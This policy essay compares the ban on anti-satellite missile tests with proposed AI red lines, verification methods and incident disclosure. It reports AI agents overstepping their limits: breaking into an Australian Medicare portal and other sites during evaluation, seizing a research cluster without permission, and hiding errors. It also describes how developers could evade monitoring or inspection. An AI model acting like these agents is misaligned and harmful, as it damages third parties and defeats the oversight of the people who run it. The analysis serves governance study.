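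| Developing a system with a specified property | Systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without authorisation, systems that nobody can shut down after losing control of them | Capability |

Eight of the ten therefore limit acts, although three of those require someone to measure a capability first. Only the last two would stop a developer from building something. Schwab and colleagues describe the campaign as built around capability categories. That description fits the broad dangers the campaign names, such as hacking and loss of control, better than it fits the wording of the campaign's examples.

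The wording could matter in negotiations. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Yet in November 2024 the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, which is a limit on a use rather than on a capability. A single agreement is weak evidence, but it favors starting with the first two rows of the table.

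The second row would also be the hardest to write. The hacking example would forbid the "uncontrolled release" of certain agents, but the campaign does not define "uncontrolled." Publishing the weights would surely count. Selling access with weak safeguards might too, as might giving the model to a thousand trusted companies, one of which could leak it. None of the 127 national prohibitions specifies the capability level at which it takes effect, so negotiators would have no existing law to copy.

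By mid-2026 the campaign had held six workshops and spoken with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but it reported no agreement between governments. Its hopes for the rest of the year included a General Assembly resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations, much like the step the United States took in 2022 after its promise on missile tests.

### Models that never leave the company

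A state that renounces destructive tests leaves its missiles idle until a war, but a developer that withholds a model from the public can still use it every day. A promise not to release the model would not stop staff from having it write software, run experiments or help to train a successor.

The Hugging Face intrusion is an example of this gap. OpenAI did not plan to release the research models involved, so it could have promised never to publish or sell a dangerous model and kept that promise throughout the intrusion. Strict release rules could make the problem worse. They would keep the most capable models inside companies, where outsiders have less chance to find their faults, and would give those companies and perhaps their governments sole use of powerful hacking tools. Thieves might also steal the weights and publish them.

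A rule on uses can cover more than a rule on release, because it can apply wherever the use takes place. A ban on attacking other people's computers would bind a developer's own staff as well as its customers. But governments often exempt themselves from such rules. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which include some of the uses other countries would most like to prevent.

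Companies have made some commitments that apply before release. The Global Call quotes OpenAI's safety framework, which says that above a critical level of hacking ability the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The strictness of this commitment depends on OpenAI's own judgement of which safeguards are adequate.

A developer could instead promise to apply the same safeguards, and the same restrictions on what a model may do, to its own staff as to the public. That would remove much of the advantage of keeping a model private. It would also stop some useful work, such as evaluations that require testers to switch safeguards off, so those would need an exception. A stricter promise would forbid running a model with the specified abilities, even inside the company. But a developer has to run a model to train and test it, so that promise would amount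 to a limit on building one.

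## Could a limit be set on how far AI systems act alone?

A developer or government could reserve certain decisions for people without giving up a model or keeping it from the public. The narrowest proposal covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the United States and China have both accepted it. A broader proposal covers weapons that choose their own targets. The broadest would limit how much AI systems may do by themselves to build their successors.

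### Who decides to launch a nuclear weapon

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point. Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) describes it as a bigger change for China, which had not previously taken this position. The United States had already adopted the policy in its 2022 nuclear review.

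The statement allows AI in nuclear forces. Software could analyse satellite images, warn of an attack and even recommend a launch, as long as a person makes the decision. The two leaders promised only to be "prudent and responsible" in every other military use of AI.

This was easy to accept because leaders have their own reasons to keep the decision. Handing it to software would give up their greatest power, and a false alarm could destroy their country. In the condition given earlier, *b* < *h* + *p*(*s* + *r*), the harm *h* is so large that either government would normally refrain even if nobody could catch it.

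The main exception is a government that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they respond, and so may want retaliation to go ahead without them. The Soviet Union built a system to do this, Perimeter, and put it into service in 1985. If an attack cut off the leadership, Perimeter could transmit launch orders to the missiles, although a small crew in a bunker apparently still had to act. The Western public learned of it only in 1993.

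Perimeter also shows why the promise is hard to check. An inspector would need to see launch procedures and software that governments guard more closely than almost anything else. Outside observers could not tell from a missile launch whether a computer or a president had ordered it. Even with full access, inspectors might disagree about what counts as human control. For example, an officer who has four minutes to accept or reject a computer's warning makes the final decision but has little basis for rejecting the warning.

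The statement is therefore like the American promise on missile tests, because it mostly commits both sides to what they already intended to do. It may still help officials resist a later proposal to automate the decision, but it is little evidence that the same governments would accept a limit on something they want to automate.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person activates it. Its operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Many military drones are not autonomous in this sense because a remote operator chooses each target. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

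States have discussed rules for these weapons for 13 years. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, and one of them bans blinding lasers.

Most proposals would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit those that directly target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the development and use of all others, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would prohibit weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control.

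A rule against targeting people is the clearer part of these proposals, because it depends on what a weapon's sensors are set to detect. It still has gaps, since a weapon that targets tanks also kills their crews. Predictability and meaningful control are harder to define because they are matters of degree. A missile that searches one square kilometre for ten minutes and a drone that searches a thousand square kilometres for a day both select their own targets, but the drone's operator knows much less about what it will hit. A treaty would have to set limits on the area or duration of a search.

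States can also define a ban so narrowly that it covers almost nothing. In a 2022 working paper, China described the weapons it considered unacceptable by listing extreme features, including that nobody could intervene at any point in the mission or stop the weapon once it had started. If a weapon had to have all of these features to be banned, its maker could avoid the ban by adding an off switch.

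The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Government experts had already agreed on possible elements of an agreement, but not on whether it would be legally binding. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, and seven of them, including Brazil and Austria, formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. According to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), Ukraine was among the states that supported or would have accepted a new protocol, even though it is fighting a war in which weapons with autonomous functions are used.

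The convention works by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block a ban. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the conference had to cancel several formal meetings because of Russian complaints about procedure. On 21 November, the members gave the expert group two years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that a binding treaty was still possible. The Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of 2026.

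The result was weaker than the support suggested. In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, slightly more than the 155 that voted for the 2022 resolution on missile tests. The promise on missile tests did not need Russia's consent because the United States made it alone and invited others to follow. A state could likewise declare that it will not use autonomous weapons against people.

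Such a declaration would be harder to check than the one on missiles. Anews notes that public information does not always reveal how much people were involved in a particular attack. A wrecked vehicle looks the same whether an operator or a program chose it. States would also give up more. A drone that can choose its own target can continue its attack after jamming cuts the link to its operator, so autonomy is most useful in wars with heavy jamming, and states would be most tempted to break the promise there.

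### How much AI research does AI do?

AI companies increasingly use their models to write code, run experiments and train new models. If each generation of models helps build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement, progress could accelerate. People might then have too little time to make each new system safe, or might no longer understand how it works.

A limit on this process would need a measure of how much of the work AI already does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, proposed one in June 2026. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides AI research into more than sixty tasks, from choosing what to work on to watching training runs for faults, and rates each on a scale from 0 to 5.

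| Level | Label | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy, for example for looking something up |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person does most of it and checks everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
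| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic has adopted this scale for its own research. It reported in September that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj adds in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90 percent of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

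OpenAI, which describes its progress by milestones, says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has built an "automated research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. But people still set the priorities, and high-level planning accounted for very little of what the agents wrote. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

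OpenAI aims to reach the next milestone, an "automated AI researcher," by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), this system could set its own research questions, though OpenAI says it would still work under human supervision. The main difference between the intern and the researcher is therefore who decides what to study, and that could change gradually. A system might first suggest questions for a person to choose from, then choose minor ones itself, and eventually choose most of them.

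### Why a level is harder to police than a collision

It is clear whether a test has destroyed a satellite, but a research task can fall between two levels of autonomy. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a training run failed, corrects it twice and then accepts its fix. One rater might reasonably say the agent collaborated, and another that it led.

Small disagreements like this would greatly change the total. If Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's work and more than 90 percent was rated "collaborates" or above, then at least 64 percent was rated "collaborates." A more generous rater who moved a fifth of that work up one level would raise the share that Claude led from 26 to about 39 percent, with no change in what Claude did. A developer close to a limit of 30 percent would therefore have an incentive to choose the stricter rater.

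The total also depends on the list of tasks. Epoch AI split a task when it expected AI to automate the parts at very different times, but admits that others could divide the work differently. If every task counted equally, a developer could lower its score by dividing the work people still do into more tasks. The list will also become outdated, because automated research may not resemble the way people work now.

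At present, developers rate themselves. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective," and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings for its index. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that public tests can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that nearly all of this evidence comes from patchy, voluntary company releases.

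METR has begun to provide an outside view. Its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff for a report published on 5 November 2026. AP (2026) reported their conclusion that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, though readers cannot check how it reached them.

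Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. An inspector who looks closely enough to verify the level also learns how to raise it, a problem Vaynman and Volpe call integration.

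A limit that applied only at level 5 might also take effect after the period it was meant to control, because AI could greatly accelerate research before it automates all of it. McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. Development had still doubled in speed, though he said it was hard to tell how much of that was due to AI. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, had already criticised the company for overlooking the possibility of such acceleration before full automation.

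Finally, crossing a level does not immediately harm anyone outside the company. Russia's 2021 test produced debris that other countries tracked the same day, but when Claude went from leading 25 percent of Anthropic's research to 26 percent, outsiders had nothing to notice. The public learned the index's February value only in September, when Anthropic published it with the August figure.

### Could an act stand in for a level?

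Scientists from China and Western countries proposed a firmer limit in March 2024. At a meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private conferences, they agreed on five red lines. The one on autonomous replication or improvement states that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance. The signatories included Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao.

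The words "able to" make this red line a limit on a capability rather than an act. A model that could build its own successor would breach it even if it never built one. The requirement for assistance makes the limit stricter still. A system that waited for permission and then needed no help would breach it, however carefully people had considered the request. With this wording, an evaluator could test a model before anything went wrong. But the evaluator would have to decide how much help counts as assistance, which brings back the problem of levels.

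A limit on an act would forbid one use of an ability but leave the ability in place. For example, developers could promise not to train a successor model unless a human has given approval at some stage. Outsiders could then ask whether anyone approved the training, which is a yes-or-no question.

Almost any approval would satisfy this wording. A manager could sign a computing budget in January and let agents design, train and test new models for the rest of the year. Developers would have to change almost nothing to keep the promise today, since people at OpenAI still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. They would still have to change almost nothing as the human role shrank to one signature.

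"Successor" is vague too. A developer could call a new model a specialised version of the old one, or a research tool that it never plans to sell. A better promise would avoid the word and say which steps need approval: "We will not begin a training run above a published size, or use the resulting model even internally, until a named employee has approved that step." Developers could measure size by computation, as the proposals to cap training do. The table compares the two versions.

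| What happens | Breach of the first version? | Breach of the second? |
|---|---|---|
| A manager approves a year's budget, and agents plan and run all the training | No | Yes |
| Agents train a large model and use it internally, and a person approves only its public release | No | Yes |
| A person approves each step after reading only a summary that agents wrote | No | No |
| Agents improve the software around a model without retraining it | No | No |
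| Agents build a successor through many small runs that nobody approves | Yes | No |
| Agents start a large run against orders | Yes | Yes |

The second version works best where the events it covers are rare. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. The company's systems flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, but only about 50, or one in 2,000, reached a person. People could not approve every action at that scale. Large training runs are rare, expensive and long, so waiting a day or two for approval would matter little.

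Approval could still become a formality. An employee who judges a plan that agents wrote, using test results that agents produced, is in a similar position to the officer with four minutes to assess a missile warning. Developers could ask the approver to consult an independent team and record reasons, and could protect anyone who refuses to approve a plan. These steps would make careless approval easier to spot afterwards, but no rule can guarantee that the approver understands what the system is doing.

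A size threshold would also encourage substitution. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after finding signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59 percent, but researchers moved other work onto the idle chips, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. OpenAI concludes that new controls will shift computing power to other uses. A rule on large runs could similarly lead to more small ones, so the threshold would have to count related runs together.

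The case in the last row of the table is the hardest to prevent. In July, OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of its research clusters without permission. Agents with that access might start a training run that no employee knew about, and the company would then have broken its promise even if it sincerely intended to keep it. As with dangerous tests, the promise would have to include precautions. For example, the company could configure its machines so that a large run cannot start without a key that agents cannot reach.

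Even with these weaknesses, approval of a training run is a better subject for a promise than a level of automation, because it happens on a particular date and involves a particular person. The levels could still serve as a warning. If a developer reported that AI led more than half of its research, or had reached level 5 on a task such as deciding which models to train, that could trigger an outside review or a lower size threshold for approval. A mistaken rating would then cause an unnecessary or late review, but would not by itself put anyone in breach. OpenAI already says the law should require companies to track and publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

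## Could outsiders detect a broken promise?

When a missile breaks up a satellite, anyone with a good enough radar can see the fragments, whether or not the state that fired the missile cooperates. Most of the promises proposed for AI would have to rely on evidence controlled by whoever made the promise. For example, the approval of a training run leaves a dated record, but the developer holds it.

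### How a destructive test gives itself away

The first sign of a test is the heat of the rocket's exhaust. American early-warning satellites, which are used to detect nuclear attacks, pick it up with infrared sensors soon after launch. Their data show where the missile took off and roughly where it is heading.

Radars on the ground then follow the missile, the target and their debris. A radar measures an object's distance by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so an object twice as far away returns a sixteenth of the signal. For the highest orbits, trackers rely more on telescopes, which detect reflected sunlight. After several sightings of a fragment, analysts can calculate its orbit and add it to a catalogue. The American military publishes most of its catalogue, and private companies sell their own tracking data.

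Analysts can also trace the fragments back to their origin, because a collision changes their velocity by only a small share of the satellite's 7.6 km per second. A sideways knock of 100 metres per second tilts a fragment's orbit by less than one degree, and a forward push of the same size raises the far side of its orbit by only about 370 km. If analysts run the fragments' orbits backwards, the paths converge on one place and time. The catalogue shows which satellite was due there, and the infrared record shows which launch site had fired a missile a few minutes earlier.

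Trackers can learn much less from the same equipment about a test that leaves no debris. An interceptor fired at an empty point in space produces a missile's heat and radar track, which would fit a missile-defence test equally well. Trackers can also follow a satellite that approaches others. The Secure World Foundation documents the movements of one, Russia's Luch, around the belt of satellites high above the equator. But trackers cannot tell from Luch's position whether it was intercepting its neighbours' signals or rehearsing an attack. Jamming and cyberattacks don't appear on radar. The public learned of China's reported weapon test of October 2026 more than a month later, mostly from unnamed sources.

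### What outsiders can see of AI

The supply of specialised chips, which comes from only a few companies, is the easiest part of AI development to observe. Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. A data centre can be hard to find, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

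Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. A less intrusive method would have each chip answer messages from servers in known locations. Light travels 300 km in a thousandth of a second and no signal is faster, so a chip that replies within two thousandths of a second is at most 300 km from the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted that key could fake the chip's location.

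Data centres are large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment, and many are visible in satellite photographs. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think outsiders can probably see a good deal of what AI projects are doing as long as frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but warn that this could change. A building's size and power supply indicate how much computing it could do, but not whether it is training a model, running one for customers or doing something else.

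Inspectors would need the owner's records to find out how much computation went into training. One method, compute accounting, checks whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' available time. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its owner can account for 95 percent of those hours, leaving 360,000 unexplained. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a realistic rate for an Nvidia H100 in training, two months of unexplained time would allow slightly more than 10²⁴ operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that figure as the ceiling for new training runs, so accounting for 95 percent of chip-hours would not be enough to rule out a violation.

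Inspectors could also try to tell what kind of work the chips are doing. Power use offers some clues, although Scher and Thiergart expect a well-resourced state to be able to disguise them. They think limiting the connections between chips is more promising. During training, chips must constantly exchange large updates to the model's weights, whereas a chip answering users' questions sends out little more than text. For example, engineers could arrange chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could then still serve users but not efficiently train a large model together.

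A model's behaviour is easy to test if the developer sells access to it. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that such tests miss models kept inside the company, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers and give them a safer version. Secure hardware could eventually prove that the model being tested is the one in use. Some Nvidia chips already have such a feature, but a determined government may be able to defeat it.

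Outsiders know least about how a developer's own staff and agents use a model. The evidence is in internal logs and employees' memories, and the developer controls access to both.

### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper that draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, divide verification into four tasks. For declared work, inspectors must establish that a developer produced its models and outputs as it claims, and that those models and outputs have the properties the rules require. The other two tasks are to detect hidden work in known data centres and in secret ones. A careful cheat will break the rules where inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of violations in three areas and 20 percent in the fourth, that cheat has a 20 percent chance of being caught.

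The paper then describes six largely independent layers of checking, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. The table lists the secrets at risk, which follow from what each layer has to examine.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they run | Some versions are common, but serious security problems remain | Models, code and data, if the protection fails |
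| Network taps | Devices read the traffic between chips and compare it with declared work | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but must still develop the analysis | Contents of the traffic, which may include parts of a model |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate total computation, and trusted computers repeat samples of declared work | Could suit existing chips, but has unsolved technical problems | How busy a facility is, plus the code and data in the samples |
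| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Ready, with uncertain effectiveness | Whatever the employee knows |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready, with uncertain effectiveness | Whatever staff reveal under questioning |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use elsewhere | Anything an agency finds, with no agreed limit |

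A rival could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make much more progress. Scher and Thiergart likewise say most of the methods they cover need years of development. They estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in under two years, then attach it to existing chips. They argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology in the meantime.

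The two papers disagree somewhat about how reliably insiders would expose a violation. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, while Baker and colleagues say this depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. If each person who knew about a violation independently had a 2 percent chance of reporting it, a secret shared by 200 people would come out 98 percent of the time. A secret shared by ten would come out only 18 percent of the time, and probably less often, because a government would choose the ten carefully.

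Small activities are also hard to detect with technical methods. Baker and colleagues mainly consider work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, partly because checking anything smaller would mean intruding on ordinary computing. A secret frontier training run would be large enough, but a dangerous hacking test, which can cost less than $200, would not. Chip features and network taps might eventually monitor work on that scale, but it would fall within the margin of error of physical sensors.

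### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government system. The government could in principle have discovered the intrusion from its own records, without anyone outside OpenAI monitoring the company's chips. It did not, and learned of it from OpenAI 84 days later.

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model on detailed research questions. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays much of a company statement. OpenAI wanted the model to answer from published statistics. It did not intend to release the model, which lacked the full safeguards of its public products.

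An agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, which the agency Services Australia runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates the intrusion to about 4 to 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* gives that date, citing Prime Minister Anthony Albanese.

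The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

OpenAI found the intrusion only because it began searching old training and evaluation records after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August but waited another 29 days to report it. At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public. This was just under 83 days after the intrusion, or 84 days counting from the official date of 18 June.

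Services Australia's security staff saw the email the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency), and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September. Albanese announced it in New York on 23 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, and that investigators would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach.

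OpenAI's description of the damage also changed. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister repeated this eight days later. But according to IT-Online, the company's later statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. Services Australia was checking its own logs against the notification, so it had some means of testing OpenAI's account, but it would not have known to look without the email.

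OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, and again before a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. By then it had notified six Australian government sites of its agents' activity. The cases varied in severity. In Victoria, agents used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system, while the material they downloaded from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public already.

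### How long the incidents stayed hidden

The table compares several AI incidents of 2026 with Russia's missile test, using the dates that the companies and governments have given.

| Incident | Act | Party responsible discovered it | Disclosure | From act to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian missile test, for comparison | 15 November 2021 | Deliberate | Same day, by the United States | Less than a day |
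| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–12 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 4–5 days |
| Anthropic's first three cases | Before 23 July | First signs on 23 July | 30 July | At least 7 days |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | After 30 July | After 30 July | Over 180 days |
| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September to the government, 23 September to the public | 84 and 97 days |
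| OpenAI agents at a New South Wales site | June | 29 September | 2 October to the public | 94–123 days |

The New South Wales dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), a blog post relaying Guardian reporting. The agents had accessed non-public historical data on bushfires. OpenAI told the state government after a 48-hour review, so nearly all the delay came before the company knew.

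Hugging Face is the only victim in the table that publicly reported the intrusion before the developer knew its agents were responsible. Even then, tracing the intrusion to its source depended on the company that had caused the harm, whereas the United States traced the anti-satellite test to Russia without Russia's help.

OpenAI has since set itself deadlines for disclosing incidents. Information Age quotes an Australian official's email, which cites news reports that OpenAI will publish incidents "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. If the longer deadline had applied to the Medicare case from 12 August, it would have expired on 28 August, 71 days after the access. Such deadlines shorten only the delay between discovery and disclosure.

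OpenAI also interprets the commitment itself. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the first cases OpenAI disclosed under the framework included models hiding errors and misusing credentials. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* called the process "internal and voluntary," though a step in the right direction.

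The table includes only cases that someone has discovered, so typical delays may be much longer than these. For example, an incident from June could have shown a delay of at most four months by 2 October. June incidents that take a year to find will not be found until mid-2027, and some may never be.

More cases are likely. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that OpenAI expected its review to take months. According to TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, the company is using AI to search 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records, which costs more than $500,000 a day. It has notified over 100 organisations, but a notice does not necessarily mean that agents broke into anything.

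Other developers may have looked less hard. *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the inquiry a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. That may well be true, but Anthropic was reporting on its own records.

### Why checking exposes secrets

Trackers can watch a satellite without its owner's permission. The American public catalogue leaves out the orbits of many of the country's secret satellites, but other observers can find some of them. To check a promise about AI, inspectors would need to go inside data centres, where compliance records are mixed with secrets.

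In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) examines this problem through a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare any training run above a computation threshold in advance and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop developing AI, but each would get warning of what the other was doing. To check that a run had stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips a facility has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers would also show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory works.

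One solution is to share only the answer to the compliance question. For instance, a chip might report a signed monthly total of its computation without revealing the code. Daley warns that even such totals reveal information over time. If a laboratory's total suddenly doubled, a rival might infer that it had begun training a new model, and could check the guess against satellite images, hiring and chip deliveries. Better AI would make these inferences easier, including those from data collected years before.

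Daley describes a feedback loop. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see, so the other side is less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand closer inspection, and closer inspection increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can therefore make agreement harder.

The 1963 test-ban talks had a similar problem. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each figure reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a scientific calculation of how many inspections were enough. Opponents of a complete ban also pointed out that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could choose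 the most alarming ones.

Daley proposes that a monitoring system let the inspected party verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, and that the two sides test possible methods of cheating together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists from many countries did something similar for nuclear tests, but their work took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI. Daley expects these measures to slow the feedback loop but not end it.

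Monitoring must also be fast. If inspectors discover a prohibited training run after the developer has finished and copied the model, they are too late to prevent the breach. A delay in detection matters less for anti-satellite tests, because the promise does not rely on stopping the missile in flight.

Victims may also have reasons to keep a breach secret. While Services Australia was still investigating, its security chief planned to seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. Temporary silence can protect a system during repairs, but it also prevents other organisations from checking whether the same agents have accessed their systems.

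### Which promises could anyone check now?

For each proposed limit, the observation that matters most is the one a cheat could most easily hide.

| Promise | Weakest observation | Could outsiders check it now? |
|---|---|---|
| No destructive direct-ascent tests | Whether an interceptor that missed was aimed at a satellite | Yes, for every collision |
| No publication of weights above a danger threshold | Whether the model exceeds the threshold | Mostly |
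| No hacking tests or training outside a sealed environment | Whether agents got out | Only if a victim notices or the developer reports it |
| Equal safeguards for staff and public | How staff use unreleased models | No |
| Human control of nuclear launches or autonomous weapons | Who or what made the decision | No |
| A ceiling on the autonomy level of AI research | The developer's ratings of its own work | No |
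| A person's approval for each large training run | Whether hidden runs exist, and whether approval was genuine | Partly, with inspectors on site |

The promise about weights is the easiest of the AI limits to check, because publication gives everyone the model. Independent testers can measure its abilities without the developer's help, though they may still disagree about the threshold. If someone leaked the weights anonymously, outsiders would see the leak but might not know who was responsible.

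Inspectors could partly verify the promise about large training runs by counting chips at known sites, reviewing records and interviewing the employees who approved the runs. These checks might be enough to regulate companies in a country whose government can compel access, but they would not yet satisfy a government that suspected a rival state of hiding a data centre.

A promise to seal off hacking tests is harder to check, even though breaking it can cause visible harm. Outside reviewers who read only a sample of the transcripts would miss most breaches. A reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs of the 141,006 in Anthropic's first review would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six break-ins. To have a 95 percent chance, the reviewer would have had to read about 55,000. Reviewers would therefore need automated tools to search almost every transcript, including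 those that contain the developer's most valuable research.

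## What would restraint cost those who accept it?

A developer would lose something by letting inspectors see its records, but it could lose far more by promising to give up some of its business. States that renounced destructive anti-satellite missile tests gave up no business, and the tests may have had little military value.

### Why destructive tests are worth little

The Federation of American Scientists gives four reasons for thinking so. Debris strikes indiscriminately, so a test can damage satellites that the tester's own forces depend on. A test is also a poor way to threaten a particular rival, because it endangers every other country with satellites and isolates the tester, since everyone knows who is responsible. It reveals little to rivals, who have already seen the same missiles in parades and in combat. A state can also check its missile without a collision, through simulations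 or interception tests.

Yet four states carried out such tests. China's interceptor had passed close to a satellite in 2006, but only a collision could prove that it would hit one. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced India's test on television two weeks before voting began in a general election, and said that India had joined the United States, Russia and China as a space power. The Federation considers what a test signals to rivals, but not how it could help a leader seeking votes.

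Russia's test is harder to explain. Russia had probably flown its missile at least ten times without hitting anything, so it had the substitutes the Federation recommends. Those flights may have left some doubt about the missile, or Russia may have wanted to intimidate other countries three months before it invaded Ukraine. Either way, it thought a collision was worth the criticism.

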